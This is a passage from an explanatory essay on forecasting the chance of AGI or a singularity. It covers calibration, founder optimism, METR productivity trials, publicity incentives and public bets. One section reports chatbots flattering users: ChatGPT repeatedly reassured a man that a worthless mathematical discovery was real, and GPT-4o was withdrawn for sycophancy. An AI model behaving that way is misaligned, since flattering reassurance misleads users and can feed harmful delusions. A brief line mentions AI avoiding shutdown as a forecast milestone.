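Hardly any of the 400 past models came from such a company, so a critic might argue that the ratio in the first column should be far higher. That argument compares the new model only with the few that share its main advantage, which amounts to discarding the other failures, as the second forecaster does.

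In the second column, the update only moves probability from other companies' models to Anthropic's, and the total for the field stays at about 20%. METR's finding may also be a reason to think that an explosion is closer for everyone. If the second forecaster raised the field's chance from 20% to 35% because of it, the estimate for Anthropic's next model would be about 5%.

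## Where personal estimates go wrong

METR's finding about Anthropic was a reason to roughly triple an estimate. But asking the question differently can change the answer by a much larger factor, especially when the probability is small.

### Small chances on a percentage scale

Most people have little practice with events that happen one time in a thousand. On a scale from 0 to 100, these events and all rarer ones fall below 1. A person who finds something unlikely but worrying may therefore say 1% or 5% without meaning one in a hundred or one in twenty. The research director of the Forecasting Research Institute gave an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A journalist had asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an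 optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

In an experiment alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, in percent. It then went back to the same group with ten events of known probability, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

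| Extinction by 2100 | Median answer in percent | Median answer as 1 in X, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. Nothing about the risk had changed, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong. The second set may not be the better one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything you can name". The experiment both changed the format and supplied the examples, so it can't separate the two effects.

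At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and would probably change their answers less. But the two estimates in the argument about Eurisko, 5% and 0.2%, differ by only a factor of 25, and a tiny fraction of the effect would be enough to account for that difference. The effect could even explain why Wired reported 5% in the same year that Yudkowsky called the risk "tiny" in his treatise.

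People usually overestimate small probabilities when they give them as percentages. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is partly because an estimate near the end of a scale has much more room for error in one direction. If the right answer is 0.1%, a careless person can be five points too high but only a tenth of a point too low. If five people answer 0%, 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average is 1.2%, twelve times the right answer, though the median is right.

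Comparison events can also correct an estimate that is too low. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger said researchers didn't yet know whether the method works in general.

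A forecaster can check for this distortion by choosing the order of magnitude before the number, as *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests. They first decide whether the chance is more or less than one in a hundred and, if it is less, whether it is more than one in a thousand. Coin tosses can serve as a scale. The chance of four heads in a row is about 6%, seven heads 0.8%, nine heads 0.2% and eighteen heads about four in a million. Someone who gives a program a 5% chance of starting a singularity should find that outcome only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. If it would surprise them as much as nine heads, 0.2% is closer to what they believe.

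A check proposed in the same discussion is to compare a person's answers with one another. Someone who gives 5% to Eurisko and 6% to all the AI programs of its day combined has given Eurisko five-sixths of the total chance, perhaps without realizing it.

### The view from inside a project

People who build a program know its plan in detail and naturally judge its chances by imagining the plan working. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call this the inside view. People who take it treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of similar cases, which usually makes their forecasts too optimistic.

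Kahneman had done this himself in 1976, when he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team disregarded his answer, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

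This story is a single case, and the expert gave his statistics from memory, but he had known them all along and hadn't applied them to his own project. A developer who knows the history of AI may likewise fail to apply it to their own program.

The best figures on founders come from Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*. In 1985 they surveyed 2,994 Americans who had started or bought a business, typically about a year earlier. They asked owners for the odds, out of 10, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would.

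| | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Gave 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave 10 in 10 | 33% | About 11% |

Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last more than five years under the same owner. About 940 of the owners were certain their own business would succeed, and 125 of those gave similar businesses at most a 4 in 10 chance of succeeding.

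Some of this confidence may have been reasonable. The survey didn't define success, a business that changes hands hasn't necessarily failed, and the answers came in steps of ten points, so "10 in 10" could mean 96%. Cooper and colleagues also had no results yet for these firms. But none of this affects the most telling result. Owners with more education, experience and money ought to have been more confident, yet these and other advantages explained only about 1% of the variation in the answers. Badly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones, so you could learn very little about a business from its owner's confidence.

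Cooper and colleagues think that people talk up a choice after they have made it, and that entrepreneurs tend to believe they control their own fate. In AI, optimists are also more likely to enter the field. Optimism may help owners work hard, since the typical owner worked more than 60 hours a week, but it can still lead to bad forecasts.

The owners gave their own businesses a chance of 8.1 in 10, or odds of about 4.3 to 1, and businesses like theirs 5.9 in 10, or about 1.4 to 1, so they gave themselves about three times the odds. As a rough illustration, if Musk's 10% estimate for Grok 5 contained the same exaggeration, removing it would leave about 3.6%. Nobody knows whether founders exaggerate a small chance of AGI as much as a large chance of keeping a business open, so this correction could easily be too big or too small.

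Developers can ask themselves the survey's second question by considering what probability they would give if a rival had the same results and made the same claim. Where similar projects have finished, they can do better by forecasting from those projects' results. Collins, in *The outside view*, notes that planners have done this for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway. In the simplest version, the forecast is the average result of the past projects. This can't supply a probability of AGI, because no AGI project has succeeded, but it works for launch dates. Anyone who had applied it to xAI's record would have expected Grok 5 to be late.

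### Misjudging one's own tools

A developer can also be wrong about something that has already happened. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterward they believed it had saved them 20%, but it had slowed them down. A job that takes an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes with it, and they thought it had taken 48.

METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The slowdown could plausibly have been as small as 2%, but even that is far from the 20% saving developers estimated. The trial doesn't explain the error. Perhaps waiting for a machine feels shorter than working, or people remember the times it did something impressive.

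METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The table gives the results of both, as METR (2026) reported them.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

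Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but the true gains were probably larger than the table suggests. More programmers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to record.

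An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used assumptions that deliberately favoured AI to estimate what the selection might have hidden, and got a speed-up of 20%.

Asking people directly avoids the problem of refusals but brings back the original one. In a survey about AI use in March 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, and warned that respondents have difficulty with complicated questions about quantities. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. For example, someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour instead of a week has saved a week only if they would otherwise have built it.

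A developer's impression of being faster is often the main evidence that an AI program is helping to build its successor. A team that thinks the program has cut working time by 20% believes it is working 1.25 times as fast. If the program has actually added 19%, the team is working at 0.84 times its old speed, and the program is slowing work on its successor. Teams can also underestimate how much a program helps, and the error may have shrunk as the tools improved. A team can measure the effect by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use the program, then recording how long the task takes. A team that is unwilling to do this may be right about how good the program is, but its estimate still rests on an impression.

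### What people gain by saying a number in public

A company that might be about to build AGI attracts more attention from investors, recruits and journalists. This gives its head a reason to announce a high probability, and the penalty for saying 10% about something that doesn't happen is very small. The incentive is easy to demonstrate, but its effect on any particular estimate isn't, because a sincere 10% looks the same as a promotional one. For example, Musk told investors, whose money he might want, that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world, but this doesn't show that he believed otherwise.

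An estimate can be too high even when the person giving it is honest. Lovallo and Kahneman argue that pressure inside organisations combines with ordinary biases to make managers too optimistic about large investments. One of those biases is competitor neglect, which means judging a plan without considering what rivals will do. It could easily inflate an estimate for a single program, because a developer who thinks only about whether the next model could be AGI will forget to divide the field's overall chance among all the laboratories.

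Fear of ridicule lowers the estimates people state. A professor who puts the chance of a singularity at 3% may have to defend that number to colleagues for years, but dismissing the idea carries little risk unless a singularity happens. We don't know how many researchers hide higher estimates for this reason. The distinguished scientist who dismissed Yudkowsky's essay may simply have thought it was bad.

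Companies can also have reasons to sound cautious. Anthropic is on record denying a doubling of its research speed more firmly in public than in its confidential report, but its motive is undocumented. The company may have wanted to avoid alarm, or it may have been careful with evidence that was hard to interpret.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is some indirect evidence that people restrain themselves when an embarrassing result could arrive soon, but it could also mean that these participants thought the danger lay further off.

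Comparing what someone tells different audiences about the same event on the same day is a better test for exaggeration than guessing at their motives. People can check themselves by writing down a probability before they draft an announcement. If the draft gives a higher number and no new evidence has come in, they raised it for publicity.

### Chatbots that confirm the belief

Someone working alone can now get an enthusiastic second opinion from a chatbot at any hour. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Later that year, Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Their study covered everyday conduct and quarrels, so it shows that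 models generally tend to agree with users, but not that they tend to confirm claims of AGI.

The New York Times described the best-documented case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that it was true was close to zero.

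A month later CNN reported on a man from New York State who had become convinced that ChatGPT was conscious. He spent almost $1,000 on a computer in his basement to house it, and began to doubt the idea after reading about Brooks. Neither man seems to have given a probability, but both treated the chatbot's replies as evidence.

Those chatbot replies were very weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot praises 99% of real breakthroughs and 90% of worthless ones. Its praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises a chance of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 91,000. Asking 50 times in the same conversation adds little evidence, because each reply builds on the ones before it. A chatbot's statement that it has woken up is no better as evidence, since it can produce the same words as part of a story.

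Asking a different model is a good check only in a new conversation. When the Times gave Brooks's conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude partway through, both responded much as ChatGPT had. It is safer to start a new conversation, present the work as somebody else's, and ask for its most serious flaw. Even then, if the model approves 80% of real breakthroughs and 20% of worthless ones, its approval raises the chance that the work is a real breakthrough from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 25,000.

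An outside expert can do more, especially if they can test the program itself instead of relying on a description. If someone claims the program improves itself, the expert can give it a task it failed last week, on a computer its maker doesn't control. Cooper and colleagues similarly advised business owners in 1988 to find board members or advisers detached enough to judge the firm objectively.

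### Numbers that are too low

Critics of dramatic claims also make mistakes, most often by treating an event as impossible because it has never happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that many important risks are unique and have no reference class, perhaps because they have never occurred. The absence of an event is good evidence that it is unlikely only if it had a real opportunity to happen. Thirty years of weak programs provide little evidence about a strong one, and hindsight bias can make their failures look more inevitable than they were.

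No program has ever started a singularity, which supports a low estimate but not an estimate of zero. Programs sometimes do things without precedent, such as winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but there are many things they will never do.

A confident calculation can also produce a number that is too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument may rest on a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full estimate has two parts:

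chance of the event = (chance the argument is sound × chance of the event if it is) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of the event if it is)

Suppose a critic argues that a program has a one in a million chance of starting a singularity, and is 99% sure the argument is sound. If it turned out to be flawed, the critic would put the chance at 0.5%. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a million to the overall estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 50 in a million. The total is about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the critic has made a mistake. Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case for this reasoning.

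This reasoning doesn't justify an estimate of 5%. The second part can't exceed the chance that the argument is flawed, so a critic who is 99% sure the argument is sound can't get above about 1% this way. The second part can also be much smaller than that, because most bad arguments against a singularity are about programs that wouldn't start one anyway.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines forecasts of human extinction from the 2022 tournament and finds several of exactly 0, mostly from superforecasters. Another count puts 13 of 161 predictions at or below about one in eight trillion. The paper leaves out the zeros, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident, and assumes the forecasters meant "astronomically low". That is a charitable reading, but no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly 0, whatever the forecaster meant.

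Critics who give a singularity claim a low probability can check whether they are really treating it as impossible by trying to name a result that would raise their estimate. If they can't think of one, the estimate is effectively zero. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, but said they would raise it to 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave that finding about a 1% chance by 2030.

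Rounding small estimates to zero causes a less obvious error. A person who gives each new leading model a 0.25% chance of starting a singularity might round it to zero because the difference doesn't matter in practice for any one model. Over sixty such models, if their chances are independent, that rounding leaves out a 14% chance of a singularity. Even a rough small number is therefore better than none when many programs are involved. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, cites a four-year geopolitical forecasting experiment as evidence that asking experts for numbers adds useful information. But those forecasts were mostly about ordinary political events, and skill at telling 10% from 20% may not help anyone tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

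## Testing one's own estimates with records and bets

It takes about 60 failures to discredit someone who keeps giving a 5% chance. If someone gives each of 60 independent programs a 5% chance of starting a singularity, and is well calibrated, the chance that all 60 fail to start one is only 4.6% (0.95^60). For someone who gives each program a 0.2% chance, it is 89%. An observer who had trusted the two people equally should now be about 95% confident in the lower estimate.

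The table shows how many failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the person's usual estimate were right. The last column assumes one claim every seven weeks, which is how often the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed.

| Usual estimate | Failures in a row | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 years |
| 5% | 59 | 8 years |
| 1% | 299 | 40 years |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 200 years |

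A single success would undo most of this evidence. The probability of exactly one success in 60 is 15% if each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and 11% if each has a 0.2% chance, so that result would hardly favour either person's estimate.

Real programs tend to succeed or fail together because they run on similar chips, learn from much of the same text and may all lack the same necessary idea. Suppose the 60 programs belong to six families of ten, and each family succeeds or fails as a whole. A 5% estimate recorded in advance for each program would then imply a 74% chance of no successes, so 60 failures would be weak evidence against it.

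That excuse only works for estimates made before the results were in. If a person gives 5% to one program, watches it fail, gives 5% to the next, and so on, the chance of 60 failures in a row is 4.6% by their own estimates. This holds however closely the programs are linked, because each new 5% should already account for the earlier failures.

### Keeping a forecast log

Few people will make 59 singularity claims and wait eight years for the results. It is quicker to log forecasts about ordinary events connected with the same program. For Grok 5, the forecasts could cover whether xAI releases it by the end of February, whether it beats Claude Opus 5.5 on a named test at the same effort setting, and whether programmers finish randomly chosen tasks faster with it than without it.

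Each entry in the log needs a date, a probability, a deadline and wording clear enough for someone else to judge the outcome. A forecaster who changes their mind should add a new entry and leave the old one as it is. Once enough entries have been settled, the forecaster can group them by stated probability and compare each probability with how often the predicted events happened. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an app, Calibrate Your Judgment, that does this with thousands of practice questions and plots the results as a curve.

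Here is an invented log of 100 forecasts by a developer, all worded so that "yes" is good news for the program.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Expected to come true | Came true | Probability after halving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 4 | 18% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 7 | 33% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 11 | 54% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 16 | 82% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 39 | |

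Any one row could be bad luck. A calibrated person would get 16 or fewer successes from twenty 90% forecasts about 13% of the time. But if the forecasts were independent, that person would fall 11 short over the whole table less than 1% of the time. The forecasts may not be independent, because one late release can make a dozen of them fail at once. The developer should count those failures as closer to one miss.

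Halving the odds fits every row fairly well, so the developer could do the same to future forecasts. A 90% forecast, with odds of 9 to 1, becomes 82%. A 5% chance of a singularity becomes 2.6%, but this extrapolates much further, since the log contains no forecasts below 10% and nothing resembling a singularity.

The right correction depends on the kind of mistake. This developer's numbers are too high everywhere. Other people's are too close to 0% and 100%, and the usual correction is to move them towards 50%. A correction strong enough to turn 90% into 75% would also turn 5% into 19%, but being too sure about release dates is not a good reason to raise an estimate of a singularity to 19%.

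It is safer to check small probabilities against other small probabilities. A developer can forecast surprises, such as a test score doubling within a month, and see how often the ones given 5% occur. Ten such forecasts a month add up to 60 in six months. If none of the 60 has come true, events the developer rates at 5% are probably much less likely than that.

### Whether training and feedback help

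The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or to no training. The course took less than an hour and covered reference classes, averaging independent evidence, updating and common biases. Each year participants could answer 100 to 150 questions about world politics and economics.

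The trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 6% to 12%. Forecasts that people said they had based on comparison with similar cases tended to be more accurate, although people may have used that method on easier questions. A previous year in the tournament did not by itself significantly improve accuracy. In the third year, untrained veterans did 9% worse than untrained newcomers.

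The benefit of training is less certain for beginners. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) re-examined forecasters who were new to the same programme, 214 with training and 199 without, and found no significant effect on accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' figures, trained newcomers did better than untrained ones in each of the three years reported, but never by a significant margin. A small real benefit would produce both results.

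The effect was larger in another tournament. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) compared a randomly assigned half-hour of training with reading popular articles about forecasting. The trained group did better by a moderate 0.56 standard deviations.

Training can also reduce overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only 3% on average, and that their worst errors were among their most confident forecasts. Training and teamwork together reduced the overconfidence to 1%.

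Feedback alone has a mixed record of improving calibration. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's own performance made them less overconfident. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found modest improvements from less than 30 minutes of training among 153 business students forecasting American college football games. But *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement in two experiments with a total of 1,481 people.

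One reason may be that a single result is such weak evidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. In its experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with the right answers, then saw an AI's answers, then worked alone. Those who had seen the AI give cautious probabilities cut their calibration error by about a third, while those who had seen confident probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers did not improve. The AI was equally accurate in every group.

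The people who improved seem mostly to have become more cautious in general, without getting much better at telling the cells apart. That helps someone who says 95% too often, but not someone trying to decide whether a program's chance of starting a singularity is 5% or 0.2%.

There is little reason to expect forecasting skill to carry over fully to such rare events. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, written by tournament researchers, explains that developing any skill takes a fairly stable environment and plenty of practice, and the tournament forecasters also had constant feedback. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) questions whether feedback on neatly defined questions prepares people for problems with no clear deadline or list of outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not help in choosing whose long-run forecasts to trust.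 A good log is therefore a reason to trust a developer's forecasts of next month's test scores, but only a slight reason to trust their 5% estimate for a singularity.

### Ordinary bets

A bet can show whether a person will act on their estimate before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance breaks even on average at odds of 3 to 1, because if they stake $100 to win $300, their expected winnings and expected loss are both $75. Ignoring risk aversion and the trouble of arranging the bet, they should accept better odds and refuse worse ones. The break-even odds are 9 to 1 for a 10% chance, 19 to 1 for 5% and 499 to 1 for 0.2%.

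In principle, bets distinguish very well between small probabilities. At odds of 50 to 1, someone who estimates the chance at 5% and someone who estimates it at 0.2% should be eager to bet against each other. But the sceptic has to put up $50 for every $1 they hope to win. If that $50 could have earned 4% interest over a year but sits idle instead, they give up $2 to win $1. Bets at long odds work better over short periods, or with the stakes in an account that pays interest.

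In 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against him, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set out five tests, of which an AI would have to pass at least three:

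- explain what happens in a film, including the characters' motives;
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not replied when they published. Nobody knows yet who would have won, because 2029 is still more than two years away. Marcus later made a bet with Miles Brundage that runs to the end of 2027. They left out robotics and agreed that a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. That rule avoids disputes over tasks nobody has attempted, but the judges must decide what would have been possible.

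Two sceptics, Barnett and Besiroglu, have already lost money on another bet from 2022. That April, their *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* answered a forum post that had given more than a 30% chance to extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. It listed seven milestones: four scores or medals on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a very expensive training run, a robot that could wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that almost never made a serious driving mistake. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even money, or by the start of 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

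One person took each bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, two years before the earlier deadline, and both paid. Barnett later thought their predictions had been poor, and that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have noticed. On the knowledge test, for instance, random guessing already scored 25%, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years.

The terms were also riskier than they looked. If the milestones were independent and each had only a 25% chance, there was still a 56% chance that at least two of the seven would happen. The bettors needed to be confident about the list as a whole, not just to think each item unlikely.

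Barnett had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so losing the bet did not commit the two men to the view that AGI was close. About three years after the offer, by one reader's count, AI had met all the test milestones but not the ones for the robot and the car. The bet was a good test of whether the two men understood the benchmarks, but a much weaker test of whether a singularity was near.

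### Paying the believer first

Someone who bets that AI will kill everybody can't collect by being right. A gentler singularity raises a similar problem, because money may matter far less in a world where machines produce almost everything. The usual answer is for the sceptic to pay in advance. The believer receives a sum S now, and repays a larger sum R on an agreed date if nothing has happened. The believer breaks even when

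S = (1 − p) × R × d

where p is their probability for the event and d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar paid on the repayment date. If a dollar then is worth 80 cents now, d is 0.8.

Suppose S is $100 and d is 1, so that money later is worth as much as money now. Someone who puts the chance at 25% should be willing to repay up to $133, someone at 5% up to $105, and someone at 0.2% up to $100.20. The difference between 5% and 0.2% is therefore about $5, roughly a year's interest on $100 at 5%, so bets of this kind barely test small probabilities. If the two people face different interest rates, the amounts they accept may reflect those rates more than their views on AI.

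The best-known bet is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. According to the terms published by Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

Rearranging the formula gives p = 1 − S/(R × d), so doubling the money implies a 50% chance of doom only if d is 1. Over 13 years, a small change in the interest rate makes a large difference to d. Because the repayment rises with inflation, the relevant rate is the real one, after inflation.

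The table also includes a bet described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on the same date in 2030. The last column rounds the wait up to four years.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
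| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |
| 10% | Below 0% | 27% |

Even someone who thinks there is no danger at all could take Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet as a fair loan at a real interest rate of 5.5%. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, without the public debate, it was just a loan.

Yudkowsky also warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. The 2026 bet is more informative, because four years of interest distort the implied probability much less. However, both bets cover every AI program in the world, so neither gives a probability for a particular one.

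Colbourn had already made a larger bet on similar terms, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His opponent sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, someone who appears to be Colbourn wrote that the only loans he could get charged about 10% interest and required collateral. If that 10% were a real rate, Colbourn's side of the bet would have been worth taking for anyone who put the chance of AI killing us above roughly 29%. The true threshold was somewhat higher, because part of the 10% only made up for inflation.

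Another commenter pointed out that a believer who has to lock up €20,000 to guarantee repayment would do better to skip the bet and spend some of that money now. Without a guarantee, the sceptic has to worry that someone who expects the world to end won't save enough to repay. The bet works only if the sceptic trusts the believer, or if the believer has income that they can't spend yet.

A bet on a changed world in which people survive can avoid prepayment, because the winner should still be alive to spend the money, though it may no longer be worth anything. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's 20-year bet with Karnofsky on extreme economic outcomes. Karnofsky accepts that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Caplan agreed to try to count production that official statistics might miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in space. The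 loser pays as soon as the result is clear.

### What a refusal reveals

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take their bet or admit that his forecasts were little more than hunches. His silence is weak evidence that they were hunches. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that half a million dollars was a trivial sum to him, and accepting would have given his critics publicity and committed him to their definition of AGI. If someone in his position who sincerely believed the forecasts would ignore such an offer 90% of the time, and someone who didn't would ignore it 98% of the time, then silence favours insincerity by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

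A refusal also means little unless the odds match the claim. A critic of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that the post it answered had claimed only about a 30% chance of dangerous AI, while the 2030 bet required more than 75% confidence in the milestones. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who accepted the 30% figure should give them a much higher chance. This is reasonable, but a person could accept both numbers and still decline. Another reader noted that even a certain winner would earn only 33% over eight years on the money at risk, which is less than 4% a year.

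Accepting a bet shows only the minimum probability that someone gives to winning it. After taking the 2030 bet, Barnett said he thought his chance of losing was above 50%. This was consistent with taking the bet, because at odds of 3 to 1 in his favour he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Caplan complains more broadly that people who expect AI to destroy the world should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This argument has some force against someone who puts the chance of doom within a few years at 90% and can get an unsecured loan, but almost none against someone who puts it at 5%. At 5%, the danger lowers the expected repayment on a $100 debt by only $5, and many people would also rather not be ruined in the 95% of cases where the world survives.

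A better test is to ask someone who refuses a bet to propose their own terms. Someone who really gives Grok 5 a 10% chance of AGI should be able to name a test, a deadline and odds a little better than 9 to 1 at which they would bet. If they turn down every version, including their own, and the stakes are large enough to matter to them, it is hard to believe they ever put the chance at 10%.
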